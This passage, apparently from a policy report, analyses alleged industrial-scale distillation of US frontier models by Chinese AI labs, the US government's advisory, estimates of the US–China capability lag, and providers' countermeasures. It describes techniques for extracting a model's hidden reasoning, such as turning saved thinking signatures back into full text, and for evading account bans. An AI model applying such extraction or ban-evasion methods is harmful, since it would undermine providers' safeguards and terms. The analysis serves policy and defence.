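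The two counts for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter fell within the later period, the September count would include over 120 million new ones. Alibaba's traffic may have risen steeply after 5 June. The new exchanges would average about 2.2 million a day over the remaining eight weeks, which is compatible with the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have found accounts it had missed in June.

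None of these numbers measures how much training data the companies collected, because AI companies also use Claude for ordinary programming. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for model development. The content of the requests is better evidence of training than their number. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering, and then turned the results into fine-tuning data. Over ten days, Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges through a process that cleaned up reasoning it had already captured from Claude. It is hard to see a use for this material other than training.

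Anthropic also says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It could have seen what SenseTime did with Claude's answers, because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. The division of the totals among companies is less certain, because some of the accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

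### Relayed customers and hidden reasoning

In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of passing off Claude as its own model. When customers queried Kimi, Moonshot forwarded some of the queries to Claude and returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. DeepSeek recognised these tools from strings of text in the customers' requests. Xiaomi sent its customers' saved sessions to Claude, but apparently did not give them Claude's answers.

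A company might relay requests just to give its customers better answers or to use fewer of its own chips, but Anthropic also claims that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and built software to extract Claude's reasoning from them. Real requests would be useful for training because they show what customers want and are more varied than prompts a distiller writes in bulk. However, the 300,000 relayed requests are about 1 per cent of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, so they do not show what most of the traffic was for.

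The relay does not seem to have been very selective. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance data on a person in Chengdu. The user thought they were asking Kimi, but Moonshot sent the request to an American company. Probably no one at Moonshot had looked at it first.

Claude's API returns a "thinking signature" in place of the full reasoning trace, and the provider uses the signature to look up the trace when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek both allegedly saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

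At the end of September, OpenAI described a similar attempt on its own models and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The numbers it gave were fairly small. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes low-volume activity from 1 July, then spikes on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

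OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of this campaign but was not sure that all the users were working together. It called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. The case is therefore much better evidence that users tried to get hidden reasoning than that anyone trained a model on it.

Outside researchers have confirmed that the technique could work, but have not established who used it. In early July they took encrypted reasoning from frontier models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave each model's reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. Tom's Hardware reports that these attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings.

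### The US government's advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made their own accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

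The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies identified them. Intelligence agencies may well have sources that the companies lack, but it is hard to tell how much of this information is independent of the companies' reports. The agencies also conclude from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the Chinese developers' model development, not a supplement to it. Scale alone cannot establish that, since a developer could run a huge campaign and still depend mostly on its own work.

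The entry on DeepSeek lists a dozen US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but several of those US models did not exist when the original R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek kept updating both, so the next table compares the dates of the updates with those of the listed models.

| DeepSeek version | Release date | Listed US models that had come out since the previous row |
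|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3, first update | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, update | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Later versions can explain part of the list. The R1 update could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and FDD mentions claims at the time that it drew on Gemini. The update could hardly have used much from Claude Sonnet 4, which came out six days earlier. GPT-5 came out two weeks before V3.1, which left very little time to collect its answers and train on them, so V3.2 is more likely to have used it. V3.2 is also the only version in the table that could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

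The model names make sense if "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, but the stated period does not. It ends in mid-2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have combined several campaigns under the dates of the first, or given the wrong end date. This mismatch makes the entry unreliable about which US model contributed to which Chinese one, but it does not show that DeepSeek did no distilling.

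The most contested claim about a single model concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and described as on a par with Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions White House claims that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) that researchers soon objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

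The agencies then stated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month does not clearly support this. Anthropic describes the campaigns it found as aimed at its Opus models and says that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered.

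The timing was also tight. US export controls had interrupted access to Fable, and Anthropic announced only on 30 June that customers would get it back. By 22 July, K3 was out and the accusations had begun. The claim may still be true, because Moonshot could have used Fable before the controls or bought other people's logs. The campaign that OpenAI detected doesn't support the claim, because its main spikes came on 24 and 25 July, after K3's release.

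### What Chinese documents show

The best evidence from outside the US companies comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published Reuters' findings in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the published papers, which anyone can check, researchers say which US model they used and what they did with its answers.

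In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming work, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the same.

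A paper from April 2025 is more directly relevant because it was written by employees of Alibaba, a commercial competitor of OpenAI. They report that they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the replies, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. But the paper concerns smaller models and one kind of skill, and such projects use tiny amounts of data compared with the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

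Cheung also found a paper in which members of a Chinese military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised code almost as well. He notes that publication usually lags the experiments by a year or two, so these papers mostly concern US models from 2023 and 2024. They show that distillation was familiar and widespread, but provide little evidence of how companies built their leading models in 2026. CNAS adds that a former ByteDance engineer, Zhang Chi, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was common.

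The government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but contain no instruction to distil American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have in recent months asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins, which suggests they are unsure which side of that line they are on.

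### The denials, and what Western developers do

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also did not reply to questions about its April 2025 paper. DeepSeek's statement about R1 covers only its base model's training data and predates the claims about July 2026.

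China's government defends distillation. On 9 September, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the US allegations groundless. The ministry considers distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accuses Washington of applying a double standard to suppress competition, as Chen and Li report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In July, Beijing had already accused US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to the headline of an AFP story, Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

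Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that the method is common. Western developers distil their own models to make smaller versions, and they distil other organisations' models with permission. CNAS notes that the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, used distillation in developing its Olmo 3 model, and that OpenAI sells business customers tools for training their own versions of its models. Even the advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows this kind of use, so training on its outputs would not be unauthorised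 distillation.

US companies can also be accused of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and it has faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how readily commentators brought this up when Anthropic published its February claims. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position but doesn't affect whether it identified the right accounts.

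The main difference between the Western examples and the alleged campaigns is whether the model's developer permitted the distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Breaking these terms is not necessarily a crime, and a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, cited by Cheung, argues that they are practically unenforceable because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. But CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials, such as fake identities and stolen payment cards, to access US models probably breaks American criminal law, whatever the customer does with the outputs.

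## How much of the US–China gap does distillation close?

To estimate how many months of work distillation saves Chinese developers, researchers need to know how far Chinese models trail US ones now and how far they would trail without distillation. Researchers can measure the current lag reasonably well, but they can only infer the second, because nobody has seen the models Chinese developers would have built without distilling American ones.

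### How far behind are Chinese models?

No single benchmark works well as a yardstick over several years, since the best models eventually answer nearly every question and the early ones answered almost none. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and its method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

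score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50 per cent. The slope a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. Software picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores, so a model can have a rating even if it lacks scores on some benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

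The lag on a given date is the time since a US model first matched the rating of the best Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released on 24 September 2025, has a rating of 145.3. The first US model to reach that level was OpenAI's o3, rated 146.8 and released on 16 April, so the lag was a little over five months. Neither Kimi K2 Thinking nor DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Qwen3-Max that autumn, so by mid-December the lag had grown to eight months.

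According to Epoch AI, the most capable model in the world has been American at every point since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The average is more reliable than any single estimate because the ratings are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8, barely above the original R1, to 153.2, above every US model on sale at the time.

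The newest estimate of the gap is close to the average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Other groups' estimates differ somewhat. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, and that it had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI rating of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, then repeated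 the calculation with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Who made the estimate | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, using the ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
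| Epoch AI, as Tom's Hardware reports it | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best US model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But a percentage lead can correspond to almost any number of months. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, its ECI rating was only 5 per cent below that of GPT-5.2, yet o3 had achieved a higher rating than V3.2 seven and a half months earlier.

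All these figures are backward-looking. Policymakers may care more about how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best US model, which depends on future progress. scaling01 expects them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, by about March 2027. That 11-month lag is roughly twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3.

### Why benchmark scores may overstate Chinese models

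The table's two estimates for Kimi K3 differ by a factor of more than three, probably mainly because they use different tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot announced K3 with results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or agent skills. None of the 35 tested cyber skills or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

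Developers everywhere choose flattering tests, but Chinese developers may have more reason to. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that their approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to US developers than they are, because they need momentum and name recognition. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's private testing fits Lambert's argument, placing the model nearer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics. CAISI's verdict also calls for some caution because, as The Decoder points out, CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China.

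A student model learns from the teacher's answers to questions its developer chose, and a developer who wants good scores will choose questions that resemble the benchmarks. Some of the progress that distillation makes in closing the gap may therefore appear only on benchmarks.

Release dates also hide some of the US lead. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests adding about two months to the measured lag, because US developers often hold back their best models while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

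User impressions fit the ECI better than the near-tie on the Artificial Analysis index. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, found that in coding sessions K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which would put it three and a half to six and a half months behind (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). K3 also fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after several US companies had released new models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

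### How much computing power does distillation save?

Estimates of what distillation contributes usually start from computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability. If distillation lets a developer reach that capability with a third of the compute, its multiplier is 3.

Anson Ho uses this approach in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). He considers developers with about a tenth of the compute of their leading rivals, and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A more efficient method narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more. Ho doubts that inventing new algorithms does this, because richer developers can run more experiments and can copy whatever the poorer ones publish. He makes a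 similar point about researchers taking ideas to new jobs, since they move in both directions. Distillation is more one-sided, because the developer with the best model has no better one to learn from.

Ho first considers DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models. Judging by their GPQA scores, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than models trained in the ordinary way, but their MATH scores suggest a reduction of a hundredfold or more. Ho finds the difference between these estimates suspicious and looks for evidence from a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Some of that efficiency came from improvements other than distillation, so he treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have contributed.

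His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters, yet people who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini compares less well on the ECI, where it scores 144.2, a level that o3 had passed nearly four months earlier. OpenAI could train the smaller model on anything the larger one produced, but it still lost several months of capability by making the model smaller.

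Ho concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. He calls this a weak guess, partly because one of his examples saves training data and another saves parameters, and it is unclear how either translates into compute. He also expects a much smaller student to lose some of its teacher's breadth, and a distilled model to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Providers could withhold their best models, and the student's owner still has to build and pay for its own reinforcement learning.

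The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation wins back 6.5 months of the lead that US developers should get from having more compute. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and past scaling suggests that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on AI and other global problems, describes the effect of distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two descriptions are consistent, because it would take two fourfold gains to cancel a sixteenfold disadvantage, so one closes half the gap, and 6.5 months is half of 13.

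Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gets a similar result. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the current lag at three to six months and reports his estimate that it could almost double without distillation. If so, distillation shortens the lag by somewhat less than three to six months.

IFP calibrated its figure partly on the same R1 experiments that Ho used, so the agreement among these estimates is less reassuring than if they were independent. In those experiments, the teacher's owner trained small student models with full access to the teacher. No one has published a comparable experiment on a frontier-sized student that learned through a rival's API.

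### From a multiplier to months

Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer uses, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold each year, and that distillation has a multiplier of k. The time saved is the time t that the frontier would take to grow k-fold:

gᵗ = k, so t = ln k ÷ ln g

If each year developers use five times as much compute and better algorithms make that compute three times as productive, g is 15. A multiplier of 3 then equals log 3 / log 15, or 0.41 years, of progress, which is about five months. A multiplier of 5 equals about seven months.

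The next table shows the months saved at different growth rates. A rate of 8 could mean that chip supplies or budgets were slowing the growth of compute, and a rate of 30 could mean that algorithms were improving twice as fast.

| Multiplier | g = 8 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 8.1 |

The faster progress is, the less time a given multiplier is worth. IFP's figures treat a sixteenfold advantage as worth 13 months, which implies growth by a factor of about 13 per year.

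The same formula gives a rough check on the estimates. At g = 15, a tenfold compute disadvantage corresponds to a lag of about ten months, and a sixteenfold one to about 12. The measured lag is only six to seven months. The difference of about three to six months, equivalent to a multiplier of 2 to 4, should be the net effect of everything that helps Chinese developers catch up and everything else that holds them back. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased US models to the measured lag reduces the difference to between one and four months.

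Other help from abroad also contributes to that total. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and Chinese engineers' daily use of US models. ChinaTalk adds that anyone a few months behind can buy older datasets at a fraction of the original price. An estimate of six months for distillation alone leaves almost no room for these other sources, unless Chinese developers also have handicaps besides compute. They may well have some, such as poorer data, but an estimate of two to five months fits more easily with the measured lag.

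The calculation is only illustrative. It treats capability as a single quantity that rises with effective compute, but distillation helps some skills far more than others. It also applies k to everything a developer does, although distillation replaces only part of the work. If distillation eliminated half of a developer's compute needs and left the rest unchanged, the multiplier would be 2, however good the teacher model was. Extra compute also cannot shorten some steps, such as preparing data or finding out why a training run failed.

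The steadiness of the lag between Chinese and US models is poor evidence for either distillation or independent research. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the popular argument that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this steady lag of a few months better than independent research does. But by the formula, a steady compute ratio would also produce a steady lag. If US developers always have ten times as much compute and both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the lag stays at ln 10 ÷ ln g years without any distillation. Ho suspects that the overall compute gap has changed little.

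### Do Chinese developers depend on it?

The strongest claims that Chinese developers depend on distillation come from the US government and from the companies whose models they distil. The September advisory called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. The NSA's announcement, quoted in PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), added that distillation lets them keep closing the gap without the high cost of the research and computing power behind frontier models. Anthropic has argued that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Neither the government nor the companies have published an estimate of how much each factor contributes.

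Lambert is more sceptical. He calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" because a developer that lacks a good training pipeline for some skill can improve enormously by buying examples from the best model, while other skills gain little. By his estimate, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. That could meaningfully improve a model's later training, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. But using such data well takes research, and a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse. He would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' results, and he doesn't expect anyone to easily measure its effect as a number of months.

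*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation matters most when a developer fine-tunes a model on a teacher's reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, especially when the model is entering a new field such as research physics. Distillation's share of a model's final ability shrinks as the reinforcement learning that follows contributes more. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and builders of open models have had trouble improving their recipes by switching to stronger teachers.

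Beren Millidge, who works at the US company Zyphra, which distils other models itself, doubts that losing access would hamper Chinese developers massively. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Purchased reasoning mainly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains.
2. A model can find a starting point without a teacher. DeepSeek showed this in the original R1 paper by training one version with reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the result a little odd.
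3. Chinese developers could also pay experts to write worked solutions, as US developers do. They prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

Millidge argues convincingly that Chinese developers could continue without distillation, but less convincingly about how much time they would lose. Distillation could save them months even if other methods could replace it. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces did much better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Distillers also use US models to grade answers and write exercises, which helps increase the supply of training tasks, which Millidge considers the real bottleneck.

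A post on the blog Interconnected describes this bottleneck from the Chinese side. Its writer visited most of the leading Chinese labs and found no industry comparable to the US firms that pay professionals to produce training data. One team had tried Chinese vendors and given up because the quality was poor. He sees distillation as a quick fix for this shortage and thinks losing it would be a "temporary setback", since a data industry needs little capital or technology and would appear once there was demand. He also thought that labs inside large companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi hardly needed distillation, because they have data from their other businesses. He noted that Anthropic had not accused any of these labs, though it has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi.

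Some of these views may be compatible if losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback. A developer that lost access to its teacher model might fall several months behind while it hired experts and built new datasets, then make up part of the delay. Estimates such as IFP's describe the benefit while distillation continues, whereas Millidge mostly describes what would happen once Chinese developers had adapted.

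Lambert seems to have written both posts before Anthropic published its far larger September counts, so he may have underestimated how much the Chinese developers were collecting. But his point about reinforcement learning does not depend on those counts, and other specialists also doubt that distillation explains everything. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to the original research that Chinese labs publish. When K3 came out, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder. Even if Bakker is right, distillation could still close the gap by several months.

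### Can a student match its teacher?

Early research suggested that models trained on a chatbot's answers gained little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but tests of specific abilities showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data did not heavily cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve their base models.

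Reasoning traces changed this by giving the student a procedure to learn. The datasets also grew, with DeepSeek's R1 examples containing about 27 times as many tokens as the largest dataset Gudibande's team used. Students trained on these examples learned to solve problems they had never seen. They also started from better base models. The older finding still seems to hold for factual knowledge, which OpenAI's mini models also tend to lack, according to Ho.

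The White House took a position close to Gudibande's in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, claiming that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The next day, Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. His team had a private set of ten penetration tests, in which a model must find and exploit a real vulnerability that the team had discovered earlier, such as one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which some people accuse of being a distilled copy of Claude Opus 4.6, did better on the tests than Opus 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6.

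The vulnerabilities are not public, so a developer could hardly have tuned its model to these tests. But there are only ten scenarios, and Lebovic doesn't claim that they cover the models' overall abilities. No one outside Zhipu knows how much GLM 5.1 learned from Opus, either. The White House may therefore be right that a student model rarely matches its teacher across the board, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the student will be weaker at any particular dangerous skill.

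A student model can surpass its teacher in several ways. Its developer can combine the best answers from several teachers, start from a stronger base model, or continue with reinforcement learning once the student can learn nothing more from the teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. It also helps if the teacher's developer releases new models slowly, because the student can keep improving while the commercially available teacher stays the same.

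Usually, though, the student comes out well after its teacher. A Chinese developer cannot collect answers until the US model is on sale, and then needs time to filter them, fine-tune its own model, run reinforcement learning and test the result. Ho allows about three months for a training run alone. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after a major US release. By then the US developer often has a better model. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's tests, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both available by late April, beat GLM 5.1.

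AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese press account of a staff meeting at which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would struggle to move ahead that way. Another report said his motive was to avoid angering the White House.

### What evidence would settle the share?

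ByteDance's ban on distillation could serve as a natural experiment. If distillation is worth several months of progress, ByteDance's models should slip relative to those of Chinese rivals that continue to distill. But ByteDance has more money and more data of its own than an independent lab like Moonshot, so it might keep up even if distillation helps.

A wider test may already be under way. Anthropic claims that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. If that reduction lasts, the lag should grow towards a year if IFP is right, but widen only slightly or soon shrink back if Millidge is right. The result will take at least two rounds of releases to appear, because Chinese developers can keep training on the answers they have already saved.

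The US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months under the combined pressure. A nine-month lag would show that the two measures had worked together, but not how much was due to distillation.

Comparing skills could help separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing a teacher model. A chip shortage should slow progress fairly generally, while losing a teacher should do the most harm in the skills Chinese models had learned most from it. ChinaTalk believes that agentic coding is the main such skill, and also the one where Chinese models are closest to US ones. The evidence is mixed, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro closest in mathematics and considerably further behind in software development.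 Mathematics is also where reinforcement learning works best without a teacher, because a program can check the answers.

Researchers could get the cleanest evidence by training two copies of the same large base model with equal compute, only one of them on answers bought through an API. They would then take both copies through full reinforcement learning and compare them on private tests. The published studies of hidden reasoning come close, but every model they compare was trained on another model's outputs. Chinese developers have probably run the comparison with an undistilled model, if only to decide whether the API answers were worth the money.

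## Can providers stop distillation while still selling access?

Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but nobody has published evidence that they can stop it while selling answers to the public. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large falls in how much hidden reasoning outsiders can extract from their models. The figures are the companies' own and cover only this hidden reasoning. The answers are harder to protect because customers pay for them.

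### Banning accounts

The simplest defence is to check who customers are and close the accounts of those who distil. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign starting, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In two hours, a campaign could still complete about 250,000 exchanges at the peak rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and Asianet Newsable reports that the pace rose significantly over the summer.

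These numbers measure the effort to stop distillation more than its effect. Anthropic acknowledged in February that when it bans an account, a new one replaces it. Bans therefore raise the cost of distillation, and they raise it more the sooner each account is closed. Suppose a new account costs $5 (an invented price) and an exchange uses 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which would cost 7.5 cents at the Opus 4.5 list price. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, so replacing them would add roughly 6 per cent to the bill. If Anthropic had closed every account after 56 exchanges, the average in Moonshot's customer relay, the bill would have more than doubled.

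Providers can also make accounts harder to get. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. In early November, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), says that companies reselling direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval since 20 November. Apps that only include a model as a feature do not need approval.

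Some honest customers lose their accounts too. Many of the users who complained of mass bans at OpenAI on 8 November had resold credits or shared subscriptions, but 机器之心 also found some who said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented, and the outlet's link between the bans and distillation was a guess based on social media posts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes an Anthropic engineer who admitted that abuse filters had banned some users by mistake. That crackdown targeted tools posing as Anthropic's own software, but automatic bans for distillation could go wrong in the same way.

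### Spotting distillation in the traffic

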